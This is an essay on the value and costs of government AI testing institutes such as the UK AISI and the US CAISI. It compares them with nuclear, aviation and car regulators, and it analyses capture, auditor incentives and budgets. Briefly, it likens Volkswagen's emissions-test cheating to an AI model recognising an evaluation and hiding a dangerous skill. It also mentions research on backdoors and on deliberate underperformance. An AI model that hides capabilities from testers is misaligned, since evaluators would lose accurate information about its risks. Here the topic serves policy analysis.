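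The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is only partly to blame for how few reactors the United States has built. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing became expensive, and utilities cancelled dozens of orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. NuScale's first customers abandoned their project in 2023, after the NRC had approved the design, because the expected price of the electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Nobody knows how many more reactors would have been built under a quicker regulator, but the NRC's caution probably did a lot of harm, since coal plants supplied much of the electricity instead and their pollution killed people every year.

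Congress and the president have tried to speed up the NRC. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress cut the fees for reviewing advanced reactors and told the agency not to restrict nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. He also told the outside experts to concentrate on new or important questions, and let the agency add people who license reactors while cutting staff elsewhere. Concentrating on what is new makes sense, because experts who have thoroughly checked one standard design should be able to approve the tenth copy quickly. But if the agency had too few qualified reviewers, a deadline would only encourage them to look less closely.

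### Cars and the tests they learn to pass

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which does not approve models before they go on sale. The agency buys some cars from dealers to test them, investigates complaints and can order recalls. Buyers therefore get new models without waiting for a government review, but some faults are discovered only after people have died.

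General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was being driven, cutting the engine and disabling the air bags. The company's compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths. An NHTSA official suggested an investigation in 2007, seven years before the recall, but the agency decided against it. NHTSA later admitted that its staff had not properly understood how the air bags worked. General Motors had also withheld information, but engineers who understood air bags better might have known what to demand.

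NHTSA has also published crash-test results since 1979, giving carmakers a reason to do better than the legal minimum. It has a private rival, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. In 2012 the institute started crashing the front corner of cars into a barrier to simulate a common kind of accident that the government's ratings did not cover. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested earned one of the top two grades. Insurers pay for injuries no matter who built the car, so they gain from accurate tests. The institute's success is good evidence that a private organization can test products independently.

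Carmakers soon strengthened the part of the car that the new test hit, which made cars safer, but mostly on the driver's side. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had the top grade for the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

Volkswagen went much further by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars contained such software. Recognising a test in this way would count as evaluation awareness in an AI model, but the software had no aims of its own and did what its developers wanted. An obedient model could likewise hide a dangerous skill during tests if the company that built it wanted it to.

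A small team at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with portable instruments. Volkswagen blamed technical faults. Engineers at the Californian and federal environmental agencies spent more than a year testing and rejecting its explanations, and the company confessed in September 2015 after the regulators threatened to block its new models. The university team found the discrepancy without government staff, but it could not have forced Volkswagen to answer. Without the engineers, the agencies' lawyers would have struggled to tell which of the company's excuses were false.

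### Which agencies do we remember?

These cases are a poor sample of what happens when governments hire experts. Books and inquiries cover dramatic failures and famous rescues, and the agencies that still exist may be the ones that worked best. Suppose governments set up technical teams for 40 technologies, ten of the teams were worth their cost, and governments later closed 20 of the other 30. A historian who studied only the 20 surviving teams would find that half were worth their cost, although only a quarter of the original 40 were.

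Thalidomide is better evidence than most, because the same drug went on sale in some countries and not in others. But we remember Kelsey because the drug she delayed was dangerous. We would not remember a reviewer who delayed a harmless sedative for a year, or the people who needed a drug that another reviewer held up. The record is also biased against regulators, since nobody can identify the passengers who are alive because an FAA engineer rejected a bad design.

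Some agencies also survive without being useful. In 1897 Congress created a federal tea-tasting system, in which experts set standards for imported tea and government examiners tasted samples to check whether shipments met them. President Nixon tried to end it in 1970, but tea importers liked it, it cost only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and it lasted until Congress abolished it in 1996. Congress was right to abolish it, because anyone who buys bad tea can taste that it is bad and choose another brand, and the FDA still checks imported tea for contamination.

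At the Civil Aeronautics Board, a more expensive example, economists and lawyers decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge, until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984. Passengers can compare fares themselves but cannot inspect an engine, and Congress left the FAA's safety work in place. The board has few defenders today, unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, whose closure people still regret.

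### When does in-house expertise pay?

A biased sample can still suggest what to look for, especially with the tea tasters as a contrast. Four conditions made government experts more useful.

| Condition | Clear example | Weak example | Obedient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product can harm people who didn't choose it | A reactor's neighbours | Tea | Strong for cyber-attacks and weapons, weak for a badly written letter |
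| Buyers cannot see the faults | Thalidomide | Tea | Strong for secret loyalties, weak for everyday mistakes |
| The technology changes quickly | Car electronics | Standard reactor designs | Very strong |
| A few companies supply it | Large airliners | Tea | Strong for the leading closed models, weaker for open ones |

The first two conditions give a government a reason to step in, because customers won't correct a fault they can't see or one that hurts only other people. But they don't show that the government needs its own engineers, since it could make companies pay for the damage and let them decide how to prevent it. This works for a dented car, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt the company or a harm that nobody can trace to its source.

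The other two conditions are better arguments for permanent staff. When a technology changes quickly, officials who learned it ten years ago will misunderstand it, as NHTSA's did with air bags. When only a few companies make a product, most of the people who understand it work for those companies. View from the Wing gives rough figures of 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA only needs enough engineers to choose the riskiest parts of a design and check them without relying on Boeing. Having few manufacturers also makes this cheaper, because a team that knows two or three of them well can cover most of the market.

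Obedient AI meets all four conditions when a government wants to know whether a leading model could help someone attack a power grid. It meets fewer of them when an office buys a chatbot to summarise meetings, because the staff can compare the summaries with what they remember and change suppliers. The history of regulating older technologies is therefore much stronger evidence for a specialised team that deals with severe and hidden dangers than for government review of every AI product.

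### Where AI differs

AI products change much faster than aircraft. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017, 56 months later. AISI estimates that open models match the hacking skills of closed ones within four to seven months. A model review that long would give open models time to catch up at least eight times. An AI institute has to give useful answers within weeks, so it needs its staff, computers and tests ready before a model arrives.

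Engineers also have a settled theory of how aircraft structures fail. A wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load its designers expect in service. They can calculate that load and then bend a real wing to check. Nobody can calculate from a model's parameters which request will make it fail. An AI tester therefore gives less assurance for the same effort, and has to spend more time researching the tests themselves. The contrast is weaker for aircraft software, since no simple calculation could show how frightened pilots would react to MCAS.

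Developers can update an AI model after its release, sometimes overnight. Aircraft designs also change after approval, but more slowly. The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967, and Boeing had to reassess only the parts of the MAX that it had changed or that the changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this method dealt well with individual changes but poorly with their combined effects. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA update the rule, and lists that recommendation as still open. An AI developer could likewise make ten small updates, none of which seemed to need a new review on its own. To catch their combined effect, an institute could compare each version with the last one it had fully tested rather than with the version just before it.

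The FDA has found a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe changes in advance, along with the tests it will use to check them, and then make those changes without a new application. This suits a program that reads X-rays, but it would work less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know what new abilities an update will bring.

The last difference is that AI models are easy to copy, which affects testing in two ways. First, a released model can be impossible to withdraw. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, airlines had fewer than 400 of them, all in known locations. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it, so a test before release is worth more than a similar test of an aircraft. Second, copies of a model are identical until someone alters them. The FAA has to make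 sure that every finished aircraft matches its design, whereas an AI institute can test one copy of a model and learn about all the unaltered ones. It therefore doesn't need an equivalent of the inspectors who check aircraft one at a time.

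## Could industry and private auditors do the work instead?

Public and private testers each have their own reasons to fall short. A government cannot assume that a public testing body will keep serving the public, since the federal tea tasters kept their jobs long after anyone needed them. The best-known account of how public bodies go wrong comes from "public choice" economists, who assume that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as companies do.

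### Three worries about public testers

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Suppose a testing rule that only large developers can afford keeps newcomers out of the market and costs each of 50 million customers £2 a year in higher prices. If five developers share the £100 million, each gains £20 million a year and can profitably spend some of it lobbying for the rule. No customer would spend an afternoon opposing the rule to save £2. Stigler's examples include American road haulage, where a federal commission licensed carriers and their number fell even though many new firms applied.

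AISI and CAISI don't license anyone, so a developer can't use them directly to shut out a rival. But they need access to developers' upcoming models, which developers can withhold. An institute that expects to lose access over a harsh report may soften it without anyone asking.

William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) describes a different problem. He assumed that the head of a public bureau wants the largest possible budget, because pay, prestige and power tend to grow with it. The bureau also knows its costs much better than the politicians who fund it, and can offer them a whole programme to take or leave. Suppose each round of model tests costs £1 million, and Q rounds a year bring benefits, in millions of pounds, of

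1.8Q − 0.04Q².

Each extra round is then worth less than the one before. Ten rounds are best, since they cost £10 million and bring £14 million. Twenty rounds cost £20 million and bring £20 million, so the institute could ask for 20 and truthfully tell its minister that the programme pays for itself, even though the last ten would cost £10 million and bring only £6 million. To find this out, the minister would probably have to ask the institute what the last ten added.

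If alignment proved easy, the staff who test for hidden aims would be the obvious people to ask whether anyone still needed those tests, and they would have a reason to say yes. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that officials usually behave as Niskanen assumed. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he argued that senior officials often prefer interesting work in a small team to a large budget from which they gain little personally. The American institute also has not grown as Niskanen's model would predict. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

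The last worry is the "revolving door" between regulators and industry. Both institutes hire from the companies they test, because few other people have the skills. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, had led alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Former employees may see problems the way their old colleagues do, and staff may go easy on a company they hope to join.

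Evidence from other agencies is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the American financial regulator who later joined firms defending its targets had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. A tester who finds a fault that OpenAI missed might impress OpenAI in the same way. An institute that banned former employees of AI companies would lose much of its talent, so it makes more sense to keep recruits from working on their old employer's models for a few years and to make them wait before they take a job with a company they have tested.

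### What would capture look like?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reply that critics allege capture too readily. A regulator may agree with a company because the company is right, or make a bad decision through ignorance. They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, an investigator has to say what would have served the public, then show that policy moved away from that towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry did something that could have caused the move.

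They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. An institute that softened one report in ten would still be worth having if the other nine were useful, and its government should try to fix it before closing it.

An investigator who suspected that developers had captured AISI could compare its drafts with its published reports. Suppose AISI found equally serious faults in two companies' models, and only one of the companies had given it early access. If that company complained and AISI then delayed the report on it, that would be good evidence of capture. A scientist's move from AISI to Google DeepMind would be weak evidence by itself.

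AISI's public record so far suggests that the companies it tests have not captured it. It published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, models from the two companies whose cooperation it needed most. In September, news reports said both companies might withhold new models from it. Nobody has shown that the findings were the reason, but AISI's managers probably wonder whether they were, and the tone of its next reports will be worth watching.

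### CAISI's troubles in 2026

The American institute's problems in 2026 came mainly from the White House. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he left after four days. According to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department said it had decided on somebody else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House demanded his resignation after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

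A government can reasonably worry about a director's ties to a company he will test. But the government could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic, as courts do with judges who have a conflict of interest. Removing him after he had started suggests that politics mattered more than a consistent rule about former employees.

In May the department deleted its web announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within a week of publishing it and gave no explanation, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

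The Wall Street Journal published the most serious story on 9 June, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the president's 2 June executive order. The sources also said that White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement, and that some in the administration resented Cairncross for giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

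The security argument for the halt has some merit. Criminals can use a report that ranks models by hacking skill to choose one, and attackers can use a description of a jailbreak until the developer fixes it. A civilian agency that published results on hacking might also reveal what the NSA's classified test measured. A pause while officials decided which results were safe to release would have been reasonable.

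A general halt is harder to justify. Developers publish many such results themselves, and CAISI could have left out its methods and any unrepaired weaknesses. In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise and accepted its role, but asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

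The halt was only partial, so the public still got some information about Chinese models. CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and UK AISI and CAISI released one of Kimi K3 six days later. But in a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had reportedly dropped results on Chinese propaganda from its latest reports. CAISI had instructions under the administration's own AI Action Plan to study this and publish as appropriate.

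By then CAISI had lost another director. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration had not said why. The head of NIST became acting director while keeping his own job, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, when AP reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told AP that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the institute more attention and money, while critics feared that officials would change or bury its findings.

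The secrecy extended beyond the institute. In September the administration agreed to give documents about its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Neither Stigler nor Niskanen describes this case well. The institute did not grow, and the industry did not silence it. OpenAI asked the government to give the institute more resources and responsibilities. Stigler might have suspected that OpenAI wanted a friendly examiner, but the company could equally have wanted a competent one instead of unpredictable decisions from the White House. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them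 in June, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

This is still a government failure, and it matters as much as capture when a government decides whom to trust with testing. Because no law protected CAISI's work, a few officials could remove its head and decide what the public learned, which would have been harder to do to a private auditor.

### What do private bodies gain from finding faults?

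Developers have the best access to their own models, and they sometimes publish unwelcome results. In early 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Many developers also have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will add if a model has them. But the company writes the framework and can change it. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so those requirements could weaken just when competition was most dangerous.

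Companies could instead regulate one another through an industry body. NDTV reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for one in 2026. He wanted it modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. Members of such a body have some reason to be strict, since a disaster at one company could bring harsher laws for all of them. They also have a reason to write standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet, which is Stigler's complaint about government regulation. A federal agency has to approve most of FINRA's new rules. Similar oversight of an AI body would need officials who could tell whether a proposed test improves safety or mainly adds expense for newcomers.

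Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have more reason than most to want accurate tests. In 1894, American fire insurers supported the new laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they paid for the fires that bad wiring caused. Something similar could work for ordinary AI accidents. If agents delete customers' records a few hundred times a year, an insurer can learn which products are worst and charge their users more.

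Insurance works much less well for disasters. Suppose a developer has £10 billion in assets and £1 billion of insurance, and a criminal uses its model in an attack that does £50 billion of damage. Even if a court held the developer fully liable, the developer and its insurer could pay at most £11 billion, so neither has a financial reason to prevent the other £39 billion of harm. A court might also decide that only the criminal was liable. And insurers can refuse to cover a risk they don't understand. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced terms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

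### Why an auditor might go easy on its client

A company that pays for its own audit can usually hire somebody else next time. Let V be the value of the client's future fees, r the increase in the chance of losing the client after a critical report, q the chance that someone exposes a lenient audit, and D the damage to the auditor if that happens. Leniency pays if

r × V > q × D.

Suppose an auditor's future fees are worth £20 million and a critical report raises the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor £6 million on average. If there is a 5% chance that someone exposes a lenient report, at a cost of £50 million, leniency costs only £2.5 million on average. A conscientious auditor might still report honestly, but it could lose business to a less scrupulous competitor.

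This happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Pay was not the only cause, because the agencies also relied on bad forecasts of house prices.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is better evidence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a new system in which someone else chose the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the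 factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Each change, and two others that governments have tried elsewhere, affects a different part of the inequality.

| Design | Effect on the auditor | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund | Lowers r, because the client cannot dismiss a critic | Someone has to judge which auditors are competent |
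| Independent testers repeat some audits at random | Raises q | The testers need to be as skilled as the auditors |
| Victims can sue a careless auditor | Raises D | Auditors may refuse risky clients |
| Auditors may not sell the client other services | Lowers V | Fewer firms may want to audit |

If repeated audits raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 20% in the example, leniency would cost £10 million and no longer be profitable. The ban on other services became American law after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

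Easy alignment would make audits cheaper, since an auditor could have an obedient model read a developer's logs and report honestly on them. But it would not make the auditor honest, and an auditor who wanted to keep a client could also have the model find milder wording for a bad result.

### Letting private regulators compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further than private auditing. Under their plan, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents, licenses private regulators to achieve it, and can revoke the licence of any that fails to do so. Every AI company must buy regulation from one of these regulators, which compete on cost and convenience. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a ministry and change their methods faster. Anthropic would be one of their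 customers, so Clark has an interest in the design.

The plan works best when the government can count failures. If cars running one regulator's approved software crash twice as often as those running another's, officials will soon notice. Counting works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a lax private regulator's clients cause a catastrophe every 50 years on average, while a strict one's clients cause one every 500 years. After five years, there is about a 90% chance that the lax regulator's clients will have caused no catastrophes, compared with 99% for the strict one's. Developers would have good reason to choose the lax regulator if it were cheaper. Officials would have to judge the regulators by their tests and methods, which takes the kind of expertise that the plan was supposed to let the government do without.

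California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, borrowed part of this idea. The state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models, and could withdraw the licence of any that lost its independence from the industry. A developer whose certified model hurt somebody would gain a defence in court. Participation would be voluntary, but protection from lawsuits could be worth a great deal to developers. A careless certificate would be especially harmful because a victim could lose both the safety check and the chance of compensation. An attorney general's office employs mostly lawyers, so it would need engineers to judge whether certifiers were doing their work carefully.

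Another Californian bill, AB 1405, is more modest. In its 2025 form, it would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. The register would identify the auditors but not show how good they are at finding faults.

A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license and oversee private auditors, according to Transformer. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Europe's voluntary code for the most capable models calls for outside testing but exempts developers in some cases, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

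### The accord and the clearinghouse

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the accord will have the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

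Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and see much more than a visiting tester can. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match it. An embedded evaluator could watch a model throughout its training, which AISI cannot do. But people who share an office with a company's staff may grow reluctant to embarrass them, which is why the nuclear regulator rotates its resident inspectors. The companies can also limit the evaluators' access or end the arrangement.

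The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would deal with both problems. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from participating developers, and assign auditors to companies, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. But joining would be optional, and a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. The scheme would therefore need some reward for joining, such as eligibility for government contracts.

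The proposal's argument for private auditors also counts against its own clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A White House that could silence CAISI could also press a federal clearinghouse to assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company. Drawing lots in public among qualified auditors would make this harder, though the president could still try to influence who counted as qualified.

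### How many experts does it take to check the auditors?

A government that relied on private auditors would still have to decide which ones to license. It could set an exam like the auditing games researchers have run, giving each auditor 20 models that each contain a planted fault. If the pass mark were 15, an auditor that finds 80% of such faults would pass about 80% of the time, and one that finds only half would pass about 2% of the time. But somebody would have to build the models, keep the answers secret and write a new exam when the old one leaks.

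The government would also have to repeat some audits. Suppose private auditors examine 30 models a year and a state team repeats one audit in five, chosen at random. If an auditor goes easy on three clients, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that the team will recheck at least one of them. If each repeat takes four people six weeks, the six repeats take 144 person-weeks, or about three full-time staff. Adding the work on the exam, complaints and research to keep the tests up to date, the whole team might need 15 to 20 specialists. This is a guess, but it is far below AISI's technical staff of more than 100.

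The specialists would have to be as good as the auditors, because a tester who cannot find a fault will not know that an auditor missed it. They would also need legal access to the same models and records.

Private auditors are least suited to testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a major cyber-attack when the tests depend on secret intelligence. Even some people who are wary of regulating AI want the government to keep that work. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has proposed leaving much of AI regulation to private bodies. But he defended the US AI Safety Institute in early 2025, when a White House memo on dismissing recently hired staff threatened the jobs of nearly everyone there. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in Hyperdimensional, he argued that the federal government should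 have a strong capacity to test what frontier models could do for determined malicious users, and that the institute should get more money.

Ball's argument is about misuse, so it would still hold if alignment proved easy. He also thought that a testing body without regulatory powers avoided most of the political dangers he worried about. CAISI had no such powers in 2026, and the White House sidelined it anyway. Without making the institute a regulator, Congress could give it a basis in law, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish whatever is safe to release.

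## Do these uses justify an institute's budget?

A government that does its own weapons testing and rechecks the work of private auditors still has to decide how much to spend. Britain and the United States have chosen very different amounts.

### What AISI and CAISSI cost

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million a year. In the 2025 Spending Review, which set British departments' budgets, the Treasury gave it £240 million out of £2 billion for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so AISI's share averages £60 million a year. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). Funding of £66 million a year is therefore at most £660,000 for each of them, and it also has to pay for policy and operations staff and research grants.

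The chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the number of years this covers. The money would raise AISI's budget to about £106 million a year if spread over three years, or to £90 million if spread over five.

Published figures for the American institute, CAISI, differ because they count different things. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, says the institute also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives up to $15 million for 2026. The loan covered only those two years, and the 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September, which fits the $10 million a year that ABC News reported in November.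 The president requested $27 million for 2027, but only Congress can provide it.

AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the American center's, which is right if the center has $15 million. ABC News put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which fits if the center has $10 million and AISI's budget is the £60 million average.

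CAISI's headcount is less clear. Transformer reported in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff, so CAISI probably employs a few dozen people. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. That would be a large loss for such a small body.

### The $84 million estimate

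IFP estimated the cost of doing all the tasks that the Trump administration has given the center. The last column below divides each line by $350,000, roughly what IFP allows for one technical employee, including costs beyond salary.

| Task | Cost a year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
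| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Support staff, overhead, contractors and computing power | $32.0 million | |
| Total | $84.0 million | |

The $32 million is left over after the four tasks. IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, adds 10% for overhead, and then adds 10% for contractors and 8% for computing power. Those rules give a total of $74 million to $79 million, somewhat less than IFP's "up to $84 million".

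IFP calls this an exceptional return on investment because it is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. Both comparisons show that Washington could afford the center, but they don't measure how much harm it would prevent. Testing a model for hacking skills also doesn't cost more in a country with a larger government budget.

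IFP's cheaper version would cost $26 million. It would run basic tests on American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but do little with industry or other countries.

### A bill to put the center into law

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the center a legal basis, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

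The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. According to Transformer, the lower figure was due to a House rule that capped what the bill could authorise at $20 million.

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) limits the center's hiring as well as its money. The center could hire no more than 15 experts outside the normal civil service pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary. IFP's plan has ten times as many technical staff. The bill also lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, and doesn't give the director a fixed term. The White House could therefore silence the center as it did in 2026, although it would need Congress to abolish the center.

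Two provisions would help people judge whether the center is worth its cost. The Commerce Department would have to report each year on the center's goals and how it measures success, and the law would expire after five years. If governments learned before then that alignment was easy, the expiration would give Congress a set time to reconsider the center's purpose.

### Which work would lose its purpose?

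AISI does not publish its spending by subject, but its published work gives a rough idea of what would be cut if alignment were known to be easy.

| Loses its purpose | Keeps its purpose | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for alignment research | Tests for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons | Technical and support staff |
| Research on controlling misaligned models | Attacks on developers' safeguards | Computing power |
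| Tests for hidden aims | Studies of persuasion and emotional reliance | Security clearances and secure offices |
| | Work on child sexual abuse material and voice fraud | Testing software and agreements with developers |
| | Comparisons of Chinese and American models | |

The grants are the easiest item to put a figure on. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that its Alignment Project was funding 60 research projects and had £27 million in total. Partners contribute to that sum, so ending the project would give the government a one-time saving of less than £27 million. Other AISI grants would still serve a purpose if alignment proved easy. According to the UK government, a separate £5 million fund pays for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure.

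Some projects help with alignment but would still be useful if it proved easy. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, listed ten of AISI's achievements that year, and none was purely about alignment. One was a study with Anthropic of how corrupted training data can plant a backdoor in a model, which matters just as much if the model is obedient. Another was a set of methods for detecting models that underperform on purpose, which would still be useful because a company could order an obedient model to underperform.

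CAISSI would lose much less, because nearly all its published work fits in the middle column.

### Why shared costs should be counted once

Suppose an institute has four programmes, on hacking, biological weapons, persuasion and alignment. Each spends £5 million on its own specialists and equipment. All four share £40 million of computers, secure offices, testing software and support staff, so the institute costs £60 million. If the whole £40 million were charged to each programme, the total would look like £180 million, and closing the alignment programme would appear to save £45 million when it would save little more than £5 million.

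Leaving the shared costs out is just as misleading. If each of the four programmes brings benefits worth £16 million, the institute is worth £64 million and costs £60 million. If the government then learns that alignment is easy and closes the alignment programme, each of the other three still brings benefits worth more than three times its own £5 million cost. But together they bring only £48 million, and the institute costs £55 million. Unless the institute can also shrink its shared costs, its work on misuse may not be enough to justify its budget without the alignment programme.

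Benefits can also be counted twice. If an AISI warning leads a water company to repair its network and leads Parliament to require the same repair, the government has prevented only one attack.

### A break-even sum without misalignment

Let C be an institute's yearly cost, L the size of a disaster caused by misuse, s the share of the institute's apparent effect that other bodies would have achieved anyway, and B the yearly value of its help with procurement and standards. The institute pays for itself if it appears to cut the yearly chance of the disaster by more than

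(C − B) / ((1 − s) × L).

If a disaster would cost $10 billion and we ignore other complications, an $84 million institute has to cut the yearly chance of one by 0.84 percentage points to justify its budget, and a $10 million institute by 0.1 points. That means preventing one such disaster every 119 years on average for the larger institute, and one every 1,000 years for the smaller. A loss of $10 billion is realistic, since the White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyber-attack in 2017, did about that much damage.

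| Loss | Share others would have prevented | Procurement and standards benefits | Cut needed for $84 million | Cut needed for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | None | 0.84 points | 0.10 points |
| $1 billion | None | None | 8.4 points | 1.0 point |
| $100 billion | None | None | 0.084 points | 0.01 points |
| $10 billion | 80% | None | 4.2 points | 0.50 points |
| $10 billion | 80% | A quarter of the budget | 3.2 points | 0.38 points |

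Only the costs in this table come from budgets or a published estimate. The size of the loss, the share that others would have prevented and the benefits to buyers are guesses, and nobody could observe a cut of 0.84 percentage points in the chance of something so rare. A minister can use the calculation to see what she would have to believe to justify the budget, but whether that is credible depends on how likely the disaster was to begin with. If its yearly chance is 5%, the institute would have to remove a sixth of the danger, which a good institute might manage. If the chance is 1%, it would have to remove 84%, which is hard to believe.

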